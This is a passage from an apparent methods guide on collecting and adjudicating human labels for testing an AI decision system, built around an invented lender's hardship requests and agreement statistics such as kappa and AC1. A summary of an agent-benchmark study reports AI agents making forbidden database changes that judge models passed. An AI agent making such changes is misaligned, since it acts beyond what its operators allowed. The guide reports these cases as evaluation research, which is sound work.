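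Unlabelled cases cause trouble if the analyst mistakes a blank for an answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes three annotators, one of whom seemed to disagree badly with the other two but had given a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. On those 184 items alone, this annotator's measured agreement with each colleague was about five times higher. The higher figure is not a fair estimate for the whole set either, because the other two annotators also agreed with each other more on those items. The paper recommends recording "no", an explicit "none of these" and no response as three separate things. If a rater skips a request, the lender must not record a refusal.

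### Two people in each role

The lender's panel of three cannot show whether a difference in labels comes from people's roles or from the people themselves, and labelling more requests would not help. Suppose another lender has two people in each role, and each labels 200 requests. The engineers refuse 120 and 90, and the compliance specialists refuse 100 and 110. Both roles average 105 refusals, so there is no sign of a difference between them. With only the first engineer and the first compliance specialist, this lender would have found a gap of 20 refusals and might have concluded that engineers are stricter.

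Doubling the panel would require 600 more labels for the first lender. The lender could instead have a second person from each role label 50 of the 200 requests, which would add only 150. If two engineers disagree with each other about as often as engineers disagree with compliance specialists, the lender should stop attributing disputes to department. Two people are still a small sample of a profession, and two engineers from the same team may share a habit that other engineers lack.

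With one person per role, the lender can still find contested requests, which is the main purpose of the first labels. It should describe the results as those of three people. If the engineer refused more often, the lender can report that, but it would be guessing if it said that engineering is stricter. The wording matters because someone may later propose to discount a department's votes.

### The labelling form

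If raters enter only "grant" or "refuse", their labels can show where they disagree but not why. The lender's form therefore has six fields. The middle column of the table shows what the policy specialist might enter for the decorator's request.

| Field | Policy specialist's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Grant | Shows whether the request is contested |
| Other reasonable answer | Refuse | Shows whether this rater thinks the policy supports both |
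| Rule relied on | "Documented" | Locates the wording that raters read differently |
| Missing facts | Date of return to work | Separates a thin file from a vague rule |
| Confidence | Medium | Helps decide which files to reread first |
| Reason | The photograph and the client's email prove the injury and the lost work | Gives whoever resolves the dispute something to check |

Raters may confuse how confident they are in an answer with whether another answer is also reasonable, so the instructions should give an example of each. A rater can be certain that the policy supports both answers, in which case someone needs to make a decision about the policy. A rater can also believe that there is only one right answer but doubt having found it, and then the case should be reviewed again.

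The label comes first on the form because answering separate questions about documents and dates might shift the rater's decision, as the feature questions did in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. However, a reason written after the label may be a justification the rater thought of later. The reason is still useful because a colleague can check whether the file contains what it mentions.

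The extra fields make labelling slower. If a label alone takes two minutes and the full form takes four, the 600 labels take 40 hours instead of 20. The lender could save time by requiring the last field only when a rater accepts both answers or reports low confidence, but it would then lack reasons for the disputes in which each rater felt sure, where it needs them most.

### Keeping the first labels independent

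Agreement between raters means little if one has seen the other's answer. Suppose two raters would agree on 70% of requests when working alone, but one copies the other on 30% of requests and works alone on the rest. They will then agree on

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%

The extra nine points look like the result of a clearer policy, and some contested requests no longer show up as contested before anyone has discussed them. The raters should work in separate copies of the form and not discuss the requests until all 600 labels are in.

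It is equally important to hide the AI system's recommendation from the raters. A rater who sees "refuse" starts from that answer and looks for reasons to change it, so the labels drift towards the recommendations of the system they are supposed to test. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the person who labelled the disputed responses followed written scoring rules and did not see either judge's verdict or know which version of the model had produced each response. The lender should also remove the original employee's decision and any record of later events from each file, and not reveal which requests the clerk flagged as borderline.

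If the engineer asks the coordinator whether a photograph counts as a document, the question is evidence that the policy is unclear. If the coordinator answers privately, the engineer will be working from a different policy than the other two raters. It is better to write the question down and leave it unanswered until the labels are complete. The coordinator can still help with practical problems, such as a file that won't open.

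Each rater should get the requests in a different random order. One decision can still sway the next, as happened with the asylum judges, but the different orders keep the effect from falling on the same requests for all three raters.

Hidden repeats measure how stable a rater is. The lender puts some requests into each rater's queue twice, far apart and with no sign that they are repeats. *A divided crowd doesn’t mean most people change their answers* (Ponce, 2026) analyses data from 612 people who compared the same pair of phrases twice, a few questions apart. The crowd had been divided on all 18 pairs, with between 50% and 70% choosing the majority answer. Only 12.3% of people changed their answer, whereas two different people would have differed 46.5% of the time.

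If everyone had been undecided and answered at random, people would have disagreed with themselves about as often as with a stranger. They disagreed with themselves less often, so most of the division came from people with different but fairly steady views. Some may have remembered their first answers, though, because there were so few questions. The software professionals described in an earlier section, who estimated the same tasks twice over three months, were much less consistent.

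If the lender repeats 20 requests, it adds 60 labels, which it keeps separate from the 600 first labels. The repeats give only a rough estimate of how often each rater changes answers. A rater who changes two answers out of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Pooled across the three raters, six changes out of 60 would narrow the range to roughly 4% to 20%. Repeats from the borderline group are more useful, because few people change their minds about a request with a doctor's letter.

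### What a forced choice hides

The first field on the form is a forced choice, so the rater must pick one answer even if both seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what forced-choice labels leave out by comparing them with response sets, in which a rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. A grant-or-refuse question has three possible response sets: only grant, only refuse, or both.

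In their model, an observed distribution of forced choices is the result of three things:

observed choices = forced selection × error × response sets

The terms on the right are a list of shares and two tables of probabilities, and the calculation runs from right to left. It starts with the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. Error then moves some of them to another set, for example because they missed a page. The forced-selection table gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer in it. Only raters who accept both answers have a choice at this stage.

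Take a request on which 20% of a large group of raters accept only granting, 40% accept only refusing and 40% accept both. Nobody makes a mistake. If the people who accept both choose "grant" a quarter of the time, the share who say "grant" is

20% + 40% × 0.25 = 30%

If one in ten of the raters who would accept only refusing misreads the file and accepts only granting instead, 4% of all raters move and the share who say "grant" rises to 34%. An analyst who sees only the 34% cannot tell how much of it comes from conviction, from mistakes or from a habit of choosing "grant" when torn.

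The tie-breaking habit matters most when testers compare raters with a judge model. Suppose judge A has the same response sets as the error-free raters, but outputs "grant" three quarters of the time when it accepts both answers. Overall, it outputs "grant" 50% of the time. Judge B never accepts both answers, and accepts only granting 30% of the time and only refusing 70% of the time.

| | Only grant | Only refuse | Both | Say "grant" when forced | Accept "grant" as reasonable |
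|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Only judge A shares the raters' views, but a tester who compared forced choices would pick judge B, because judge B matches the raters perfectly and judge A is 20 points off. If the lender wanted a list of requests that at least half of its staff could reasonably grant, judge A would include this request, as the raters would, and judge B would leave it out.

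Collecting more forced choices would not help, because the same 30% could also come from a group in which everyone accepts both answers and picks "grant" three times in ten. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it offers a separate answer for every possible set. A yes-or-no question would qualify if it included a clearly defined "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. The lender's instruction to choose the "better supported" answer does not qualify, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that the rater also found the other reasonable.

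### How much the choice of question changes the result

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 real rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They gave the models each task both as a forced choice and as a response set. For each measure of agreement with humans, they picked the best-scoring judge and checked how well it did two practical jobs, filtering out the same outputs as the human raters and estimating the share of outputs with a given property, such as toxicity.

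Judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The gap was usually smaller, and in some tasks both methods selected the same judge. The main cause, as in the example above, was that judges and people broke ties differently.

The researchers measured these habits with a sensitivity parameter, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented request, where "grant" is the positive answer, 70% of raters say "refuse", including 30% of all raters who would accept either answer, so the parameter is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. For judge A it is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. In an earlier version of the paper, estimates for the models ranged from 10% to 53% on a single task about the fluency of summaries.

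The experiment's results are less certain for human raters than for models. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so nobody knew the raters' real response sets. The researchers constructed them by assuming different values of the sensitivity parameter, within the range they had found for the models. If people accept a second answer less often than the models do, the penalty for using forced choices will be smaller than calculated. The calculation also uses one value for all the items in a task, though a person may well break ties differently on a photograph than on a vague letter.

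They recommend fully specifying the task or, failing that, collecting response sets. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small part of the set and use them to estimate how raters break ties. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. A team that has only forced choices and can't collect more should at least compare the full distributions of answers instead of majority labels.

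The lender's form collects both a forced choice and a response set from each rater for each request, so the lender can count how often each rater accepts both answers and which one they then pick. If the compliance specialist accepts both on 40 requests and chooses "refuse" on 35 of them, the specialist tends to break ties by refusing. If the lender had collected only the forced choices, those 35 answers would have looked like firm refusals.

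### How raters can misuse response sets

The second field takes effort to fill in. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that response sets may require more thought from raters and so cost more per label. A worse problem is that "both are reasonable" gives raters an easy way to avoid deciding. A tired rater can tick it to save effort, and a cautious one can tick it on every request to avoid being wrong.

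*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses a lenient measure of disagreement between raters. Raters placed each case on a four-level scale and could choose a boundary between two neighbouring levels if both were clinically reasonable. The distance between two ratings is the smallest squared difference between a level in one and a level in the other. A rating of "1 or 2" is therefore at distance 0 from both a rating of 1 and a rating of 2, while ratings of 1 and 4 are at distance 9. This is fair to a rater who sees two reasonable levels, but someone who answered "2 or 3" to every case would appear to agree closely with everyone, because their distance from any other rating would never exceed 1.

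A second answer can also be a real opinion that a forced choice had hidden. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and could mark a colleague's different answer as equally correct. Before this review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Counting equally correct answers as agreement and correcting errors raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. That figure combines the two changes, so it does not show how much each contributed. Raters may also accept an answer more readily once they know a colleague gave it, which is a reason to collect response sets before raters see each other's labels.

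To discourage raters from ticking "both" to avoid choosing, the lender still requires a first label and asks anyone who accepts a second answer to name the policy wording that supports it. A coordinator can then compare how often each rater accepts both. If one does so on 15 requests and another on 120, the coordinator should reread some of the 120 before treating them as evidence that the policy is vague.

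Raters who carelessly give the same response every time would also inflate the system's score. If the lender accepted any answer a rater called reasonable, one rater who ticked "both" 200 times would give every system 100%. The lender therefore treats the tick only as a proposal, and accepts the second answer only if it passes the written test for a defensible answer.

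## Measuring the disagreement and finding its causes

In the invented example, the lender now has 600 first labels, three for each of its 200 requests. The three raters agreed on 140 requests and split on the other 60.

| Engineer | Policy specialist | Compliance specialist | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Grant | 90 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 50 |
| Grant | Grant | Refuse | 24 |
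| Grant | Refuse | Refuse | 14 |
| Refuse | Grant | Grant | 10 |
| Grant | Refuse | Grant | 4 |
| Refuse | Grant | Refuse | 4 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Grant | 4 |

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two raters gave the same label. The engineer and the policy specialist gave the same label to 90 + 50 + 24 + 4 = 168 requests, or 84%. But they would have agreed on many requests by luck. The engineer granted 66% of the requests and the policy specialist 64%. If each had scattered those grants at random over the files, they would still have agreed on

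0.66 × 0.64 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 54%

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for these two raters is (0.84 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) = 0.65. A negative kappa would mean they agreed less often than expected by chance.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
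|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer and policy specialist | 84% | 54% | 0.65 |
| Engineer and compliance specialist | 74% | 51% | 0.47 |
| Policy and compliance specialists | 82% | 51% | 0.63 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It uses the average agreement over all pairs of raters, here 80%, and calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels. Of the 600 labels, 368 (61.3%) are grants, so chance agreement is 0.613² + 0.387² = 53% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.58.

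Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

On the lender's labels, alpha is 1 − 0.200 ÷ 0.475, which is also 0.58. Alpha is more useful when some raters have skipped cases, because it can use whatever labels exist. It is also more useful when labels are grades and a difference of three levels should count for more than a difference of one.

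Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible labels, the estimate is twice the product of the labels' shares. For the lender, that is 2 × 0.613 × 0.387 = 47%, which gives an AC1 of 0.62.

These four figures are close because the lender's labels are fairly balanced. They can differ widely when one label is much more common than the other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a set of annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and two people who both say "correct" almost every time would agree on almost everything by chance.

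Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Gwet designed AC1 to avoid it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%. But that estimate can be far too low. If two raters each said "correct" at random 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of cases, yet AC1's estimate of chance agreement would be under 10%. Using AC1 in effect means assuming that people who keep giving the common answer usually have a good reason.

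*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, while *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. But a low kappa on a skewed set is a useful warning, because it often means that the raters have seen too few cases of the rarer kind to show whether they can recognise them. The lender should report raw agreement, the share of cases each rater refused, and one chance-corrected figure such as kappa.

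Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the scale is unsuitable for AC1. If an analyst applied it to both statistics anyway, agreement on the lender's labels would be "moderate" by Fleiss' kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

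### What the averages hide

The largest group of contested requests is the 24 that only the compliance specialist refused. Fleiss' kappa cannot show this, because it is calculated from how many raters chose each answer, regardless of who they were. It would still be 0.58 if the engineer had made those 24 refusals instead, or if each of the three raters had made eight of them.

The compliance specialist was the lone dissenter on 28 of the 60 contested requests, the engineer on 24 and the policy specialist on only eight. The policy specialist's judgments therefore fall between those of the other two, which is why the pairs that include this rater have the higher kappas.

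Comparing only the total number of refusals can hide how often raters disagree. The compliance specialist refused 92 requests and the engineer 68, a difference of 24, but they disagreed on 52. The compliance specialist refused 38 of these and the engineer refused the other 14, so the compliance specialist was not simply stricter. The engineer and the policy specialist disagreed on 32 requests, even though their totals were almost the same, at 68 and 72.

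None of this explains the 24 lone refusals. The compliance specialist may have spotted a page that the others missed, read "documented" more narrowly, or worried about a regulator. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the labels alone don't show which one applies.

### When raw agreement rises and kappa does not

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows what can happen when raters try to agree more on a written policy. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles a simulated customer's request under a company's rules. The agent can change the company's database, for example by cancelling a flight. Im ran 2,160 of these conversations, called episodes, for an airline and a retailer.

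Im and a product manager at the same company, who had no part in designing the study, independently labelled 120 of the episodes. They saw the policy, the whole conversation and the changes to the database, but not the benchmark's answer or any automatic verdict. For each episode, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

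| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Right decision about changing the database | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Policy compliance was the hardest question, although both people had the same policy. They had decided in advance that if agreement was low, they would hold one meeting about the criteria and then independently label that question again, only once. At the meeting, they decided that an episode was compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it.

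In the second round, the two raters agreed on 89 of the 120 episodes, up from 78, but kappa fell slightly. The new criterion was more lenient, so both raters called more episodes compliant, which made agreement by chance more likely. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%, while raw agreement rose by only nine points.

The figures are precise enough to reconstruct the second-round labels:

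| | Annotator A: compliant | Annotator A: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator B: compliant | 76 | 24 |
| Annotator B: not compliant | 7 | 13 |

After the meeting, at least one of the two raters saw a violation in 44 episodes, but both saw one in only 13. In the first round, they had agreed on at least 30 violations. The meeting made them more likely to give an episode the same label, mainly because it led them to label fewer episodes as violations. There is no sign that they became better at agreeing on which episodes were violations. For counting violations, the kappa of 0.306 is therefore more informative than the AC1 of 0.595.

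The lender could make the same mistake. If it ruled that nearly anything counts as documentation, its raters would grant nearly every request and their raw agreement would rise. To check whether a clarification has helped, the lender should also measure how often all three raters would refuse a request that at least one of them would refuse.

### A judge that mostly agrees with itself

Im mainly compared automatic evaluators, using the human labels as the reference after the two annotators had settled their differences. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and returned pass or fail, and a second version of this judge also received the policy. The simplest evaluator, a rule that Im calls the boundary evaluator, checked only whether a database change was expected and whether one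 had happened.

The table gives each evaluator's agreement with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last column covers 11 episodes in which, according to the human labels, the agent made a change that it should not have made at all.

| Evaluator | Request handled | Policy compliance | Database decision | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 0 of 11 |
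| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 11 of 11 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 11 of 11 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 0 of 11 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 11 of 11 |

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Its consistency partly reflects how often it passed episodes. It passed about 96% of them, and a judge that passed episodes at random at a similar rate would repeat itself about 90% of the time. Im's counts imply a kappa of only about 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark's scoring. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

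A stronger judge helped in only one setting. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes the annotators had considered fully correct. The boundary evaluator did well on forbidden changes because it was told which tasks called for a change, but it could not detect when an expected change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

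No evaluator did better on the policy question than always answering "compliant". The two annotators also disagreed most about that question, so the labels may be part of the problem. Im therefore does not rank the evaluators on policy compliance, but does compare them on the other two questions, where the results held up when restricted to labels on which the annotators had independently agreed. The study covers two customer-service settings and judges from a single vendor, so other judges may make different errors.

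### Four causes and a test for each

The lender needs to know why its raters disagreed before it can decide what to do with the 60 contested requests. The disagreements have four causes. The counts below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Cause | Example | Test | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater overlooks the second page of a doctor's letter | The rater reads the file again without seeing the other labels | 12 |
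| Missing facts | The file proves a job loss but does not say whether the borrower has found new work | Each rater says what they would answer if the fact were known | 15 |
| Unclear rule | The only evidence of an injury is a photograph | Each rater labels the request under each reading of the rule | 18 |
| Different aims | A doctor says the borrower will "probably" be back within three months | The raters agree on the facts and the meaning of the rule but still give different labels | 15 |

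The reasons raters give on the labelling form can hint at why they disagree. A reason that contradicts the file suggests a slip. If all three raters name the same missing fact, the file is probably too thin. Raters who cite the same word in the policy for opposite answers have probably read it differently, and raters who cite different considerations may have different aims. These are only suspicions until someone runs the tests. It makes sense to check for slips first, because a second reading is quick and debating a rule is pointless if somebody missed a page.

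### Testing for slips

If the lender returned only the contested requests for a second reading, the raters would know that a colleague had disagreed, and some would change their answers for that reason alone. The lender should therefore mix in some unanimous requests. It should also count a changed label as a slip only if the rater can point to what they overlooked, because a rater torn between two answers may switch between readings without having made a mistake.

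People who label complex material contradict themselves fairly often. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered some questions twice and matched their earlier answers 82% of the time on average.

Agreement between different annotators varied much more with the question, which a single overall figure would not have shown. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for whether an answer was complete, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and staying within scope.

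The lender's second reading finds 12 slips. It keeps the first labels on record, because they show how often a careful employee misses something.

### Testing for missing facts

The lender can sometimes obtain the missing fact, but there may be no more documents to find for a request from two years ago. In that case, it can ask each rater a conditional question, such as "If the borrower had a new job starting next month, would you grant or refuse?", and then ask the same question supposing the borrower had no new job coming. If the raters agree on both answers, they agree on the policy and were only guessing differently about the fact.

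*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the best evidence that missing information causes disagreement among experts. HealthBench is a large test of how well language models answer health questions. In the data the paper analyses, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether a model's response met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

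In a separate process, physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty, if any, many of the health questions contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders disagreed on questions of each kind.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

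Missing context or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.01). This may be because physicians know how to judge an answer when medicine itself is uncertain, for example by checking that it states the uncertainty. When a question leaves out the patient's age or medicines, each physician may assume something different.

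The effect is clear, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels by source. Differences in general strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the particular case and to physicians' inconsistency. That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because their model had no separate term for the case, so it also includes variation from physicians agreeing that one response was good and another was bad. Judging by the rate of disagreement, these real differences between responses could make up more than a quarter of the 81.8%.

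Strictness accounted for little of the disagreement in HealthBench, so replacing an unusually strict rater would have changed little. This matters to the lender, whose engineer and policy specialist disagree on 32 requests despite similar refusal rates. The HealthBench data can't be used to tell how many disagreements were slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. The lender can make at least a rough estimate for its own labels from its repeated requests.

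### Matching the remedy to the cause

Supplying facts and discussing the rule both take time, so it would help to know in advance which one a case needs. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way to choose by having raters mark a range of acceptable values on a scale instead of a single value. A wide range means the rater is unsure, and the average width is the item's ambiguity score. Narrow ranges in different places mean the raters are sure but disagree. The disagreement score measures how much less the ranges overlap than randomly placed ranges of the same width would.

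The lender's "other reasonable answer" field works in a similar way. If all three raters accept both answers, each of them finds the request ambiguous. If each rater accepts only one answer and their answers differ, they disagree with each other about which answer is reasonable.

Chen and Zhang had people rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. As context, they added example sentences containing the words, or the earlier comment that the rated comment replied to. For deliberation, small groups discussed the items and wrote general guidelines, such as that condescending statements are likely to be toxic. New raters then labelled the items, given either the context or the guidelines.

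| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context (most ambiguous tenth) | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after deliberation (most disputed tenth) | 22.2% | 11.2% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but a tenth of 50 items is only five. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, even without a remedy. This tendency cannot easily explain the whole result, because the mismatched remedy did not significantly reduce the same scores.

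Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for toxicity. Neither increase was statistically significant. The guidelines did not significantly improve results across all items, and they made raters less sure of their answers on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by giving them more to think about.

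Chen and Zhang then simulated a targeted approach, giving context to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines to the most disputed tenth. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but the overall reduction was not statistically significant. A large overall effect was unlikely because at most a fifth of the items received context or guidelines. The study supports trying to match the remedy to the cause on the hardest cases, but it doesn't show that doing so improves a whole dataset.

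### Testing for an unclear rule

To test whether a rule is unclear, the lender writes out the possible readings and asks each rater to apply them in turn. For the decorator's request, the rule could be read as counting photographs as documents or as excluding them. If all three raters would grant the request under the first reading and refuse it under the second, the wording of the rule caused the split.

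An unclear rule will usually cause trouble in more than one case, so the lender can also look for patterns. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) developed a diagnostic for this in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*. They had five language models answer nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences from commercial documents, such as whether the sentence mentions a mandatory requirement. For each question, they looked only at the sentences where at least one model had answered "yes". Otherwise, a criterion that rarely applies would look clear just because the models agree that it usually doesn't apply.

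The models split three to two on 38.2% of those sentences for "mandatory requirement" and 23.3% for "perceived quality". They agreed unanimously that the criterion applied in 20.1% and 44.9% of the sentences, respectively. Rair and colleagues think "mandatory" was difficult because the instructions didn't specify whether it meant legally, contractually or operationally required. "Quality" is easier because sellers tend to use words like "premium".

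They found a different problem when they grouped the criteria into three categories. Each sentence was supposed to have only one category, but 44.6% of the sentences that fitted any category fitted at least two. An annotator who correctly sees that a sentence is about both efficiency and comfort needs a rule about which category takes priority, or permission to choose both, rather than better definitions.

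Five procurement experts labelled a sample of the same sentences. They split most often over the two categories that overlapped most in the models' answers, disagreeing on 37.5% of sentences compared with about 15% for the other two pairs. This supports the finding about overlap but is weaker evidence about "mandatory", because the experts chose categories without answering the nine questions. Language models may also share ways of interpreting text that people do not use.

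With only three raters, the lender cannot distinguish a near-tie from a lone dissent, because every split is two to one. It can still take each word in its policy, count the requests where at least one rater relied on that word, and calculate what share of those requests are contested. If the share is much higher for "documented" than for "temporary", the lender should clarify "documented" first.

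### Testing for different aims

Raters can agree about everything in a file and still want different outcomes. Suppose a doctor writes that a borrower will "probably" be back at work within three months. All three of the lender's raters accept the letter as valid documentation and agree that a three-month hardship would be temporary. The policy specialist grants the request because most such borrowers recover, and wants to avoid refusing one who would have. The compliance specialist refuses it because the lender could not defend the decision later without proof that the hardship was temporary.

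To detect this, the lender asks the raters about each part of the decision separately, after they have given their verdicts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly asked people and language models which of two responses was better, and also which had more of a particular attribute, such as detail or clarity. On 21 cases that had divided the models, seven human raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time, but on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

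The models showed the same pattern. When two of them preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one home workout case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which response was better, but all of them judged the same response to be more specific. They seem to have differed in how much weight they gave specificity.

The human part of the study is small, and its cases were chosen for disagreement about the overall verdict, so a gap between the two figures was likely. Agreement was also much weaker on attributes that concern correctness. When the models preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. "Is this hardship documented?" is closer to a question about correctness than to one about detail, so the lender should not assume that its raters agree on what a file shows and differ only in how they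 weigh it.

An unclear rule and different aims are not sharply distinct causes of disagreement. The lender could end the dispute about the doctor's letter by writing a rule that specifies how likely a recovery must be. But to choose that threshold, it would have to decide how many mistaken refusals it will accept to avoid one mistaken postponement, and the meaning of "probably" doesn't settle that.

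### Sorting the lender's 60 contested requests

Deciding why raters disagreed takes judgment, so two people should sort the contested requests independently and compare results. They will need a rule for requests that fit more than one group. For example, the decorator's file lacks a doctor's letter, but the lender could settle the request without one by deciding how its policy treats photographs. The lender therefore puts the request in the unclear-rule group, and uses the missing-facts group only for requests that no reading of the policy could settle on the existing file.

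"Different aims" also should not be a catch-all category. A request belongs there only if the raters agree on the facts and the meaning of the rule, and each can say what they are trying to protect or avoid. A request that fails every test should stay unexplained until someone looks at it again. In the invented example, the lender finds a cause for all 60, which would be unusual with real files.

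Of the 60 disputes, 33 (55%) come from an unclear rule or from different aims. Neither more careful reading nor more documents would resolve them. The lender will need a procedure for adjudicating them and someone with the authority to decide.

### Whether low agreement should block the evaluation set

Some researchers argue that labels should not be used until human raters reach an acceptable level of agreement. Mao (2026) makes this case in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a study in which AI systems wrote research questions based on older astronomy papers and raters judged whether later papers had answered them. On 90 items, a non-expert and a professional annotation team had a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading language models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but neither had a kappa above 0.21 with the professionals. Checking only the agreement between the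 models would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

Mao concludes that agreement between humans should be measured and should pass a threshold before anyone scores a judge against their labels. Mao still defends comparisons between systems that use the same judge throughout, because three judge models never ranked two systems in opposite orders. This support is weaker than it sounds, because all three models came from one company and could share a preference for the same kind of question.

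An agreement threshold would work badly for the lender. If it required a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, its set would fail at 0.58, even though the margin of error with 200 requests is about 0.09 either way. The lender could also pass by deleting five of the 24 requests that only the compliance specialist refused. It deliberately filled half of the set with borderline requests, and replacing them with easy ones would help the set pass.

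Im's treatment of the policy question suggests that it is better to restrict the conclusions people draw from the weak labels. The lender can start by testing its system on the 140 unanimous requests, though other colleagues might have contested some of them. It should not use a majority vote on the other 60 to produce a single score for all 200. Later, it can report separate scores for each level of agreement among the raters.

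Sufficiently low agreement should still stop the project. If the raters had split on most of the ordinary requests because nobody knew what the policy meant, the lender would have no standard to test the system against. Its employees would also already be giving similar borrowers different answers, so it would need to fix the policy whether or not it bought an AI system.

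## Adjudicating the contested cases

The lender in the invented example knows why its raters disagreed about 60 of the 200 requests, and now has to decide how to label each of the 60. A majority vote among the three raters would be quick, but it can overrule the one who read the file properly. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with the files on a personal computer, instead sends conflicting annotations to an additional reviewer, who re-examines the files. This review matters most for legal and financial items, where a plausible answer can be wrong because it omits a controlling clause.

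Adjudication is a set procedure for deciding the label of a contested case, and a ruling is the recorded result and the reason for it. The lender can choose among four procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they see | When it stops | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior arbiter | One experienced person who did not label the case | The full file and the raters' answers and reasons | When the arbiter rules or abstains | Slips, and facts that someone can look up |
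| Discussion to consensus | The raters together | The full file and each other's reasons | When all agree, or time runs out | Slips, and finding out which words are vague |
| Anonymous written rounds | The raters, one at a time | The full file and earlier answers and reasons, without names | When all agree, or after a fixed number of rounds | Slips, where some raters outrank others |
| Referral to the rule's owner | The person responsible for the rule | A question about the wording, with every case that depends on it | When the owner rules or declines to | Unclear rules, and different aims if the owner will set a priority |

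### A senior arbiter

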